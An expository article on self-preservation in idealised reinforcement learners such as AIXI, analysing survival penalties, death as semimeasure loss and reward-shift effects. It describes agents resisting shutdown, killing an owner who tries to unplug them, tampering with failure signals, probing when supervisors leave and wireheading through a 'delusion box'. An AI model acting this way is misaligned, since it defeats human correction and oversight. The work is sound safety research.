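# Self-preservation in reinforcement learners with hard-coded survival penalties

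## The proposal and the agents it concerns

A survival penalty is a term in an artificial agent's utility function or reward that lowers its score when a specified part of its own machinery fails. The term changes only how outcomes are scored, not what the agent believes, so a designer could in principle give one to an agent that has no concept of the machinery it runs on. The idea came up in an online argument about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

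On the forum LessWrong, Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argued through a mock dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI that such an agent cannot properly represent its own destruction. A commenter named christopherj had trouble believing this. How could something generally intelligent in every other respect never learn that it has a body and can die, or at least never come to act like an agent that had learned it? As a test case christopherj proposed AIXI with two additions to its utility function. One, the hardware clause, multiplies utility by zero if a certain computer ceases to function. The other, the memory clause, multiplies utility by zero if anything overwrites certain bits without first passing a sanity check. In symbols, for a course of events $h$ with ordinary utility $U(h)$:

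$$U'(h) = C(h)\cdot M(h)\cdot U(h)$$

Here $C(h)$ is 1 if the named computer keeps working and 0 if it stops, and $M(h)$ is 1 if every change to the protected bits passed the sanity check and 0 otherwise. If $U$ is never negative, any course of events in which either factor is zero gets the lowest possible score. The comment did not specify what the sanity check would test or how to establish that the computer had stopped.

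christopherj's guess was that this agent "would act as if it had a genocidally dangerous fear of death", even without understanding the concept. That sentence holds a claim about behaviour (the agent will act like one that knows it can die), a claim about understanding (it needs none to do so) and a claim about danger (its efforts to survive will threaten people on an enormous scale). They can come apart. An agent might guard its computer by nothing more violent than keeping away from cliffs, and then the behaviour is there without the danger. Or guarding a computer might take so much knowledge of what destroys computers that the agent already understands a good part of what death involves. christopherj derived none of the three. The one reply, from Quill_McGee, granted tentatively that the agent would not drop an anvil on its head, and objected that it would not improve itself either.

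### Percepts, policies and value

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from a numerical reward. In the general setting that AIXI belongs to, the agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. The reward can be sparse. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gave the example of +1 for winning a chess game, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and an environment is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the latest action.

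Much of reinforcement learning relies on simplifying assumptions such as ergodicity, which means roughly that the agent can recover from any mistake. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that the theory of AIXI does not assume ergodicity. This is the right choice for studying survival, because breaking its own computer is the standard example of a mistake an agent cannot recover from.

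Comparing policies requires a single number for each stream of rewards. The usual choice is the discounted sum $\gamma_1 r_1 + \gamma_2 r_2 + \dots$, in which the weights $\gamma_t$ have a finite total. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a reward of 1 in every cycle forever gives a sum of 1, and the same stream cut off after the first cycle gives 1/2. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected discounted sum.

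The proposal depends on the difference between reward and utility. A reward is a number that the agent receives from outside as part of a percept. A utility function scores whole courses of events, and the discounted sum of rewards is one example. The original AIXI maximises that sum and has no other utility function that a designer could edit. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to maximise a much wider class of utility functions over histories. To install the hardware clause, a designer would have to build it into the device that sends the rewards or replace the sum with a utility function that the agent evaluates itself. Replacing the sum is the more natural reading, because christopherj wrote of a "utility function".

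### AIXI

It helps to start with a simpler agent. AIμ already knows the true environment, which the theory calls μ, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It has nothing to learn, only a very long calculation to do. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter turned this agent into a learner by replacing the known environment with a weighted mixture of all the environments that a program could generate. The result is AIXI. In its simplest version, with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles and no discounting, the action in cycle $k$ is:

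$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In this notation, $e_t$ is the percept of cycle $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward it contains, while $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ are the full sequences of actions and percepts from the first cycle to the last. The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and each program $q$ is one hypothesis about the world. A program takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. The last sum covers all the programs that reproduce the percepts received so far and go on to print a particular future, and it weights each one by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. This weighting is the simplicity prior. Every extra bit of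 length halves a hypothesis's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. The agent learns only by eliminating programs that contradict the history.

The square bracket contains the sum of the rewards from the present cycle to the end of the agent's lifetime. The alternating sums and maximisations in front of it represent planning. AIXI averages over the observations and rewards it might receive next, assumes it will respond with the best available action, averages again, and so on until cycle $m$.

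For example, suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is true, action B earns 5 if the longer one is true, and each earns nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so AIXI chooses B even though it considers the longer program less likely.

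AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the simplicity prior. Genewein and colleagues note that other agents can still beat it in particular environments. No computer can run AIXI because the sum over all programs is uncomputable, but programmers have built approximations. Hutter reported that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a small form of poker without being given the rules. AIXI is mostly useful for studying how agents behave without limits on computing power, since more computing power would not fix a mistake that an ideal reasoner makes.

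### The Cartesian boundary and the anvil problem

Every hypothesis in the formula describes a world that receives actions and returns percepts, but not the process that chooses the actions. Critics call AIXI a Cartesian agent because this process sits outside the world and is joined to it by two channels, much as Descartes placed the mind outside the physical order. Two features of AIXI create this boundary. First, AIXI considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable, so, as Genewein and colleagues explain, it cannot treat itself as embedded in its environment. (They cite a 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues that includes such agents among the hypotheses.) Second, the row of maximisations assumes that the agent will be there, choosing well, in every cycle up to $m$. Bensinger emphasised this second feature, arguing that even if AIXI learned every detail of its own circuits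 from a sensor, it would still calculate as though its future actions must follow from its present memories.

In practice, this may lead to the anvil problem. Suppose engineers build a close approximation of AIXI and give it a robot arm. The machine might drop an anvil on its own computer, out of curiosity or for some small expected gain, because it has no good way to represent that this would end its ability to choose. Bensinger's guesses about what it would predict instead included more of the same laboratory, a clearer view without its gritty camera lens, and the ability to lift heavier objects by telepathy without its clumsy body. Experience does little to correct such predictions, since the machine has only ever seen percepts followed by more percepts. Researchers dispute how far AIXI fails to anticipate its own death, partly because some of its hypotheses stop producing percepts at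 a finite time, which one interpretation treats as a chance of death.

christopherj's clauses go around the gap without closing it. The hardware clause names a computer, and a computer is an object in the world like a shovel or a lamp, which a Cartesian agent can model as well as anything else. To leave the anvil alone, the agent need only predict that the anvil would break this object and that utility would then be zero. Whether the object has anything to do with the agent's own reasoning never enters the calculation. The memory clause covers a neighbouring weakness. Bensinger observed that punishing AIXI for tampering with its recent memories achieves little if the tampering also wipes out the memory of having tampered. A penalty in the utility function does not depend on the agent's remembering anything afterwards, because it counts when the agent compares plans beforehand.

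### Terminal and instrumental self-preservation

Self-preservation is terminal when an agent protects itself because survival scores well in its own right, and instrumental when it does so because survival helps with something else. Hutter imagined an agent of the terminal kind, a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. Its reward would combine marks from teachers with a measure of its "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts. The robot would gain reward from a full battery even when it had no use for the charge. In the same article, Hutter listed as an open question whether an agent can learn self-preservation or must have some of it from the start. A survival penalty is one way to build it in.

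The standard argument for instrumental self-preservation is Stephen Omohundro's. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take special care. The robot ranks futures by the chess it plays in them. It plays no chess while switched off, so it ranks futures in which that happens very low and chooses actions that avoid them, even if nobody gave it a goal of survival. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it gains a reason to kill the owner, since a utility function that covers only chess includes no penalty for murder.

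The two kinds of self-preservation can lead to different actions in the same situation. Suppose the robot's goal is that good chess gets played, by whatever machine, and an equally strong replacement is ready. By Omohundro's argument, the robot has no reason to resist being switched off. With the hardware clause, it still has a reason to resist, because utility is zero once the named computer stops, even if the replacement keeps playing.

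Omohundro's argument also assumes that the agent predicts it will take no further actions without power, which a Cartesian agent may not do. Bensinger used this to argue against installing a fear of death directly. He argued that an agent with a sound picture of the world and almost any goal will have reasons to avoid death, but that adding a fear of death to an agent with an unsound picture is much less likely to correct the picture. That seems right, but christopherj's comment was a request only for behaviour that looks the same from outside, not for a corrected picture.

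### Punishments and prohibitions

A survival penalty is easy to confuse with training by punishment, which Bensinger's dialogue considers at length. There a human supervisor watches AIXI and lowers its reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil or strays towards a cliff. Bensinger raised three difficulties:

- The agent learns to predict what its trainers consider deadly, so it has no reason to avoid a hazard they would fail to notice.
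- Small punishments near the edge leave open the hypothesis of a large reward at the bottom, and a good experimenter may jump to find out.
- The agent can notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button, and test what happens when the supervisor leaves.

All three arise because the trainer's button is a proxy for the danger. The hardware clause refers to the failure itself, so it applies even when nobody foresaw the hazard or nobody is watching, provided the agent can predict the failure.

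A survival penalty lowers the expected utility of risky actions but still lets the agent choose them, whereas a prohibition would remove them from its options. For example, if a plan would double the agent's utility but has a 1 per cent risk of breaking the computer, its expected utility under the hardware clause is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 times the utility of staying safe, so the agent goes ahead. A rule against every action that might break the computer would block the plan.

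Omohundro drew a related contrast in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute conference presentation. He compared putting barriers around a machine's code with building in a "revulsion" at changing it, as ways to stop the system from modifying itself. He expected a capable system to get past both. It would treat a barrier as a problem to solve, and it could satisfy the revulsion to the letter by building a separate agent to run the improved code. He offered no formal model and was discussing self-improvement rather than survival. But the revulsion closely resembles a survival penalty, and the workaround suggests that an agent will avoid only what the penalty specifies, which may be less than its designer intended.

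Three questions determine how much of christopherj's guess is correct. Does a survival penalty make an agent preserve itself? How much does self-preservation reduce the agent's other achievements, and how much does it harm people who get in the agent's way? And if the agent does behave as predicted, is "fear of death" the right name for what it has?

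## How a penalty for death changes the best choice

Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts for a while and then stop. A reward maximiser with such hypotheses can seek or avoid death even without a survival penalty. Which it does depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which designers usually treat as a matter of convenience.

### Death as a missing percept

An ordinary probability model gives the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to 1. For a program that may stop, they can add up to less, and the model is then called a semimeasure. AIXI needs semimeasures because, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, no algorithm can separate the programs that print forever from those that eventually stop, so the mixture has to include both.

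Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. For a model $\nu$, a history $h$ and an action $a$, the semimeasure loss is:

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

If a model gives one percept a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and all others 0, the loss is 0.1, and the agent faces a 10 per cent chance of death in that cycle. The loss can be interpreted as a chance of death because a policy assigns actions only to histories that end in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The definition is also very general, since some semimeasure exists for any sequence of death probabilities.

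Death can also appear in a model whose probabilities add up to 1. A death state is one that the agent can never leave and that always returns the same percept, whatever the agent does. Of the observation and reward in that percept, only the reward affects the agent's decisions, because it determines the value of dying.

Martin and colleagues proved that the two ways of modelling death are equivalent for a reward maximiser if the death state has a reward of 0 (their Theorem 5). Their construction adds a percept that stands for death to any model with semimeasure loss. This percept gets the missing probability and a reward of 0, and once it occurs it repeats for ever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the same construction without rewards. A semimeasure corresponds to a random sequence that may stop, and adding an end symbol that repeats for ever turns the semimeasure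 into an ordinary probability distribution.

To see why the repair leaves the agent's choices alone, consider the value of a policy $\pi$ from cycle $t$ onwards. Leaving out a constant that affects no choice, it is:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k \sum_{e_{t:k}} r_k \, \nu(e_{t:k} \mid h a_{t:k})$$

A policy's value weights each possible reward at cycle $k$ by its discount and by the probability that percepts continue until then and bring that reward. Adding the death state adds terms for the cycles after death, but these are all zero because the reward there is 0, so every policy keeps its value and the agent chooses as before.

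Martin and colleagues concluded that the agent behaves as though death gave a reward of 0, although that number appears nowhere in its design, and that it can take death into account without explicitly representing it. So christopherj was right that acting on a danger of death does not always require a concept of death. But the agent still needs the right predictions. If its model assigns no loss to dropping the anvil, then under Theorem 5 the agent has no reason to keep hold of it.

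### Positive and negative rewards

AIμ is the simplest agent to analyse because it knows the true chance of death after every action. (AIXI has to estimate that chance, and its estimates tend to fall the longer it survives.) Suppose action $a'$ leads to certain death, so that the loss is 1. Every percept after $a'$ then has probability 0, so every term in the value formula is 0 and $a'$ has value 0.

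If rewards are never negative, no action is worth less than 0. The fatal action $a'$ is worth exactly 0, so AIμ avoids certain immediate death provided at least one action has a nonzero value (Theorem 7 of Martin and colleagues). If all rewards are negative, any action that leaves a chance of another percept is worth less than 0, so AIμ takes a fatal action whenever it has one (Theorem 8). Theorem 8 needs strictly negative rewards because a life of zero rewards would tie with death.

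Rewards in this literature usually range from 0 to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses "hell" for a state that gives reward 0 forever, because this is the worst outcome an agent with such rewards can have. By Theorem 5, death has the same value as hell, so an ordinary AIμ avoids both equally strongly.

The dependence on sign is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference. In an environment that never ends, it raises the value of all policies equally and leaves their order alone. But a dead agent does not collect the extra amount. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, accordingly allow this kind of shift only for environments that are true probability measures. When an environment can end, adding $c$ to every reward changes the value of a policy by:

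$$c \times D^\pi, \qquad D^\pi = \sum_{t} \gamma_t \, P(\text{the agent still receives a percept in cycle } t)$$

$D^\pi$ is the agent's expected lifetime under the policy, with later cycles discounted. A positive shift favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative shift does the reverse.

Theorem 7 covers only certain death, which leaves open how much risk an agent will accept. Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment is a convenient test. The agent has two actions. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but with probability 1/2 the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth

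$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18 + \cdots\right) = 2\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac23$$

so the agent plays safe. The discounted lifetimes are 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one, which makes the effect of any shift easy to calculate:

| Added to every reward | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
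| +1 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | Safe |
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| −1/2 | 1/2 and 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| −3/4 | 1/4 and 5/4 | 1/4 | 5/12 | Risky |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |

With 3 subtracted, every reward is negative and the order reverses, as expected from Theorem 8. The row above is more surprising. Both rewards there are positive, so by Theorem 7 AIμ would refuse certain death, yet it accepts an even chance of death in every cycle. Martin and colleagues write of agents going from suicidal to "dogmatically self-preserving" as the rewards shift, but the second description fits only agents whose worst rewards are well above zero, since an agent whose rewards are merely positive may still accept a high risk of death.

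A designer can remove this sensitivity by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others. If the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, an agent that dies receives −3 at every step from then on. The risky policy spends a discounted 2/3 of its time in the death state, so its value is −1/3 − 2 = −7/3. This is 1/3 below the safe policy's −2, the same gap as before the shift. If the designer sets the death reward even lower, it becomes a survival penalty in the ordinary sense. A death reward higher than the rewards of living makes the agent seek death, which Martin and colleagues consider as a safety device.

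### Utilities for histories that end

If a history ends early, the obvious value for a sum of rewards is the total so far. Other utility functions have no such default, so in Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI, if semimeasure loss is treated as a chance of ending, the designer must assign a utility to every history that ends as well as to every history that goes on forever. The designer can include a survival penalty in the utilities of histories that end. For example, if a history ends after the agent has collected a total reward of 90, the designer could assign it a utility of 90, as ordinary AIXI does, or 0, or 90 minus a fixed penalty.

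Counting it as 0 corresponds to the hardware clause if the failure of the named computer and the end of the percepts are the same event. But a Cartesian agent may expect percepts to continue after its computer breaks, and then the clause applies to a history that has not ended. The algebra of the penalty is the same in both cases, as long as the agent assigns a probability to the failure.

Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that semimeasure loss represents death, since they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may only have run out of predictions, in which case the missing probability measures the agent's ignorance of what comes next. The model then represents a family of probability distributions, each spreading the missing probability differently over possible continuations. One cautious way to decide is to evaluate each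 policy by the worst distribution in its family, which Wyeth and Hutter do with the Choquet integral.

If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation gives reward 0 for ever, which by Theorem 5 has the same value as death, so the two readings give identical behaviour. They differ in the perilous environment, because the lowest reward there is 1. On the ignorance reading, an agent that takes action 2 receives 2 for as long as the model makes predictions and at worst 1 for ever afterwards. The risky policy then has value 4/3 and the safe one has value 1, so the agent takes action 2, which it avoided on the death reading. Shifting every reward by a constant doesn't change this choice, because the value of the worst continuation shifts by the same amount. Subtracting 3, for example, changes the values to −5/3 and −2 but keeps their order.

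The hardware clause is also harsher than ordinary AIXI. Suppose again that the agent has collected 90 and that no future reward can be negative. The worst continuation leaves it with 90, and ordinary AIXI assigns the same 90 to a history that ends. The clause assigns 0 to hardware failure, so it ranks failure below the worst continuation. Pessimism about an unknown future cannot reproduce that ranking, because even the most pessimistic estimate is 90.

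Some utility functions have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists if utility is non-negative and continuous, meaning that histories which agree for long enough have similar utilities. They give the example of an agent that is rewarded only once, the first time it takes a certain action, and receives $1 - 1/t$ if it does so in cycle $t$. The agent would always receive slightly more by waiting another cycle, but it receives nothing if it waits forever, so no policy is best.

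Summing discounted rewards until the history ends gives a continuous utility, because late rewards are small. Zeroing the utility of the whole history generally does not, because a history of any length may end in the next cycle, and its utility then falls from 90 to 0. Wyeth and Hutter's result therefore does not cover the literal hardware clause, but a best policy can still exist. In their warning example, utility rises towards 1 along a series of histories whose limit has utility 0. Zeroing cannot create such a series, since it only lowers the utility of histories that end. If the ordinary utility is continuous and non-negative, the penalised utility is upper semicontinuous, which guarantees a best policy when the agent has finitely many actions and percepts.

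### What multiplying by zero does

Let $p$ be the probability that the computer survives. The penalised utility $U'$ equals $U$ if it does and 0 if it does not, so:

$$E[U'] = p \cdot E[U \mid \text{survival}]$$

(With the memory clause as well, $p$ is the probability that both conditions hold.) Only the branch in which the agent survives counts. Suppose the agent could send its results to a colleague before a dangerous experiment, so that the work would continue if the computer failed. Sending them would gain it nothing, because everything in the branch where the computer fails is worth 0, including the colleague's success.

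Suppose plan A has a 0.99 chance of survival and a utility of 10 if the computer survives, while plan B has a 0.90 chance and a utility of 12. The expected utility is 9.9 for A and 10.8 for B, so the agent chooses B. It accepts ten times the risk of destruction for a 20% increase in utility if it survives. In general, it will take a riskier plan whenever utility given survival rises by a larger factor than the survival probability falls. This is very different from the dread of death that christopherj described.

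But if we add 100 to all utilities before applying the clause, A is worth 0.99 × 110 = 108.9 and B is worth 0.90 × 112 = 100.8, so the agent prefers A. The preference switches at an addition of 10, where both plans are worth 19.8. If we instead subtract 20 from the original utilities, A is worth −9.9 and B is worth −7.2. Certain failure is worth 0, which is better than either plan, so the agent will break its own computer if it can.

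This is the behaviour of AIμ under shifted rewards, and one line of algebra explains it. With $C$ equal to 1 on survival and 0 on failure:

$$E[(U + c)\,C] = E[U\,C] - c\,(1-p) + c$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. The other terms are the original penalised utility minus a further penalty of $c$ for failure. Adding 100 before multiplying therefore has the same effect as subtracting 100 if the agent's computer breaks, and subtracting 20 before multiplying has the same effect as adding 20 if it breaks.

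Multiplying all utilities by 10, by contrast, doesn't change the choice between A and B, so the clause's effect depends on the zero point of the utility function but not on its unit. This is awkward for a designer, because the zero point ordinarily carries no meaning. Two functions that differ by a constant describe the same preferences until someone multiplies them by $C$. An agent whose utilities all lie between 100 and 101 can gain at most a factor of 1.01, so it will never give up more than about 1 per cent of its survival probability for anything. If the same preferences run from 0 to 1, the agent may accept very large risks to get from a poor outcome to a good one.

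christopherj's comment did not fix the zero point of the ordinary utility function. Without it, the clause is compatible with an agent that accepts large risks, an agent that accepts almost none and, if utilities can be negative, an agent that wants its computer destroyed.

### The whole history or only the future

As christopherj described it, the clause multiplies all of the agent's utility by zero, including what it earned before the failure. A milder clause would cancel only future rewards. Suppose an agent has already earned 90 and must choose between a safe gain of 10 and a gamble that is equally likely to gain it 30 or destroy its computer.

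If failure cancels only future reward, the safe option gives a total of 100 and the gamble gives ½ × 90 + ½ × 120 = 105, so the agent gambles. If failure cancels the whole history, the safe option is still worth 100 but the gamble is worth only ½ × 120 = 60, so the agent declines it.

The future-only agent ignores the amount already earned and in effect compares 10 with 15. For a whole-history agent that has already earned $b$, the gamble is better only if ½$(b + 30)$ exceeds $b + 10$, which requires $b$ to be less than 10. An agent with this clause therefore takes risks when it has earned little and becomes more cautious as it earns more.

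The future-only version is hardly a new penalty, because ordinary AIXI with non-negative rewards already treats death as the loss of all further reward, provided it predicts that its percepts will stop. A future-only hardware clause changes AIXI's behaviour only if AIXI predicts that it will keep collecting rewards after its computer breaks. Bensinger worried about this mistake, so the clause could still be useful, but it would correct a wrong prediction without adding any extra aversion to death.

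Something close to the whole-history version was part of AIXI for years, apparently by accident. Leike and Hutter compared two definitions of value. The recursive definition counts every reward the agent receives, even if the environment ends afterwards. The iterative definition, which Hutter used for agents with no fixed lifetime, counts rewards only in histories that never end. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and the other gives a tiny reward $\varepsilon$, after which the environment continues for ever with no further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the first action, but the iterative agent takes the second because its definition of value doesn't count a reward if the environment then ends.

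The iterative definition multiplies by the probability of survival, as the hardware clause does, and so makes the agent avoid danger. Leike and Hutter say that the definition "conditions on surviving forever", but an agent that literally conditioned on survival would calculate as if it could not die, and would therefore ignore the danger.

The iterative definition also differs from a true whole-history clause because it adds up rewards only from the present cycle onwards, which can make the agent abandon its own plans. Suppose the agent is about to earn 90 for certain and will then face the gamble above. Before it earns the 90, it compares 100 for declining with 60 for gambling and plans to decline. Once it has the 90, the formula no longer includes that reward, so the agent compares 10 with 15 and gambles. To keep the agent consistently cautious, as the whole-history clause does, a designer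 has to use a utility function over complete histories, which keeps past rewards in the calculation.

Leike and Hutter preferred the recursive definition mainly because it is easier to approximate. They declined to discuss whether an environment can reasonably have a chance of ending. With the recursive definition, a program can compute a nearly optimal version of AIXI by revising its answer until it settles, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter proved that for some versions of the simplicity prior, no program can do this with the iterative definition. Intuitively, a reward under the iterative definition counts only if the history never ends, and no finite amount of checking can confirm that it never ends. A literal hardware clause with no time limit has the same problem.

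### When failure is certain in the end

Real computers break eventually. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, its computer has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in each cycle. The chance of surviving 1,000 cycles is then at most 37 per cent, the chance of surviving 10,000 is below 0.005 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever is 0. If the clause has no deadline, then for every policy:

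$$E[U'] = 0 \cdot E[U \mid \text{survival}] = 0$$

The conditional expectation is undefined when survival has probability 0, but the result still holds because $U'$ is 0 in every history that ends in failure. The clause meant to make failure the worst possible outcome therefore makes all policies equally good, and the agent has no reason to prefer guarding its computer to dropping an anvil on it. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties.

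Failure is not certain if the agent can keep reducing the risk quickly enough. If the chance of failure is 1/4 in the first cycle and halves in every cycle after that, the chance of surviving for ever is about 58 per cent. An agent with the whole-history clause would have strong reasons to keep reducing the risk, because if the risk never fell below some fixed level above zero, failure would be certain and the agent would lose all of its utility.

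AIXI avoids the complete tie because it averages over many hypotheses. Those on which the computer is bound to fail add 0 to the value of every plan, so they don't affect which plan it chooses. If AIXI gave 99.9 per cent of its belief to such hypotheses and 0.1 per cent to one on which the computer could run for ever with the right precautions, its choice would depend entirely on the 0.1 per cent. It would plan as though it could survive for ever, however low the probability it assigned to that. This makes it much more like the obsessive agent that christopherj had in mind than like the agent that takes a 10 per cent risk for a 20 per cent gain.

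If the clause counts only failures before a deadline, cycle $m$, every policy with some chance of reaching $m$ can have positive utility, and the agent can rank its options again. The simplest version of AIXI has such a deadline because its lifetime is fixed. But the clause gives the agent no reason to preserve its computer after the deadline. A future-only clause needs no deadline, since the agent keeps whatever it earns before the failure and, if rewards are positive, prefers to fail later.

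### Fixed and infinite penalties

Instead of multiplying by zero, a designer could subtract a fixed amount $K$ when the computer fails:

$$E[U'] = E[U] - K\,(1-p)$$

Here $U$ still counts when the computer fails. Suppose plans A and B yield 10 and 12 whether or not the computer survives, with the same survival chances as before. With $K = 50$, A is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and B is worth 12 − 5 = 7, so the agent chooses A. Adding 100 to all utilities gives 109.5 and 107, which still differ by 2.5. Multiplying the ordinary utilities by 10 while leaving $K$ unchanged gives 99.5 and 115, so the agent now chooses B. Under a fixed penalty, then, rescaling the ordinary utilities can change the agent's choice, but adding a constant to them cannot. The reverse is true of the multiplier.

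The number $K$ is easy to interpret. The agent will sacrifice up to $K/100$ units of utility to lower the risk of failure by one percentage point, however rich or poor it is at the time. In the example, the penalty has to exceed 2/0.09, or about 22, before the agent prefers the safer plan. (How large a penalty a learning algorithm needs in practice is a separate, empirical question.)

The immunity to shifts applies to constants added to the utility of a complete history. If the designer instead adds a constant to the reward in each cycle, and rewards stop at death, the term $c \times D^\pi$ returns and a longer life again earns more of the constant. When failure is eventually certain and the penalty does not depend on when it happens, $K$ lowers the value of every policy equally and does not affect the agent's behaviour. If the agent discounts the penalty like any other reward, it gains by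 postponing the failure. With weights that halve in each cycle, a ten-cycle delay divides the penalty by 1,024, so the agent has a strong incentive to survive the next few cycles and very little incentive to survive the next thousand.

With an infinite penalty, an agent that has one risk-free plan will choose it over any risky plan, however much reward it gives up. AIXI never has a risk-free plan, because for every action, some of its hypotheses predict failure. Every plan therefore has an expected utility of minus infinity, and AIXI cannot rank them.

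The natural fix is to compare plans first by their probability of failure and to use ordinary utility only to break ties. Such an agent would give up everything else it values to reduce the risk by one part in a trillion. If failure is certain in the long run, though, all plans tie on the first comparison, and the agent chooses as if it had no aversion to failure, unless the designer counts only failures before a deadline.

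Penalties that are always finite but have no upper limit also cause problems. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that if an agent's hypotheses include all computable functions and its utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of any policy is undefined. The proof needs several assumptions, one of which de Blanc conceded may not be so plausible. A penalty that grew without limit, for example with the number of cycles the agent loses by failing, would make the utility function unbounded.

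The whole-history multiplier also fails when utility is unbounded, even for an agent that knows all the probabilities. Suppose the agent can repeatedly double its utility at a 1 per cent risk to its computer. Accepting $n$ offers multiplies its expected utility by $(0.99 \times 2)^n = 1.98^n$, so one more offer is always worth taking and no stopping point is best. But an agent that accepts every offer is certain to lose its computer eventually, and the multiplier then makes its whole history worth nothing. If utility has an upper limit, the doubling must end at some point, and the agent then has no reason to keep gambling.

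## What the penalty is attached to, and what the agent therefore protects

The calculations so far assumed that the factor $C$ is 0 exactly when the named computer has failed. In a real design, something has to detect the failure. The device that sends rewards could detect it, or the agent could read it from its percepts or infer it from its model of the world. christopherj did not choose among these options, and the choice matters because an agent protects whatever its score depends on.

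Suppose the cooling pump in the named computer is wearing out. If the agent carries on as before, it will earn 10 units of ordinary utility, but there is an even chance that the computer burns out first and the clause cancels all of it. Replacing the pump costs 2 units and cuts the risk to 1 per cent. Tampering with the signal that reports the failure costs 1 unit and leaves the risk at 50 per cent. Suppose also that the agent wrongly expects its percepts to continue after the computer burns out. The three options then have these expected utilities:

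| Where the failure registers | Replace the pump | Tamper with the signal | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | 7.92 | 9 | 5 |
| Percept history | 7.92 | 9 | 5 |
| World model | 7.92 | 4.5 | 5 |

Only the agent with the world-model clause replaces the pump. A reward maximiser that expects its percepts to stop when the computer fails has little need for the clause. It expects no rewards after the failure, so tampering falls to 4.5 in the top row too.

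### The reward signal

To put the hardware clause into the reward signal, a designer would program the reward device to send 0 in every cycle after the computer fails. If the agent runs on that computer, no agent is left to receive the zeros. The device also can't take back rewards it has already sent. To cancel an accumulated reward of 90, it would have to deliver a reward of −90 before the computer stopped. The agent also has to guess that the rule exists, because its history contains no example of the rule before the first failure.

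An agent that does predict the zeros can also avoid them by changing its own inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that can do this through a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The program can turn any observation into any other. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, and the agent has to discover the box by exploring.

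Ring and Orseau presented their results as "statements" with supporting arguments and gave full proofs only where they could. Statement 1 concerns a reinforcement learner with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle, since the agent can set its reward to 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore start using the box, at the latest, when:

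$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an average reward of 0.5, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. Once it uses the box, a zero from the hardware clause is an input it can turn into a 1, like any other.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others, first with the box alone and then in environments that can also overwrite the agent's code:

| Agent | Source of utility | With the box | When the environment can overwrite its code |
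|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Sets its reward to 1 | Guards its code, so as to keep the box set to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal reached | Forges those observations | May look for a safe place first, then use the box |
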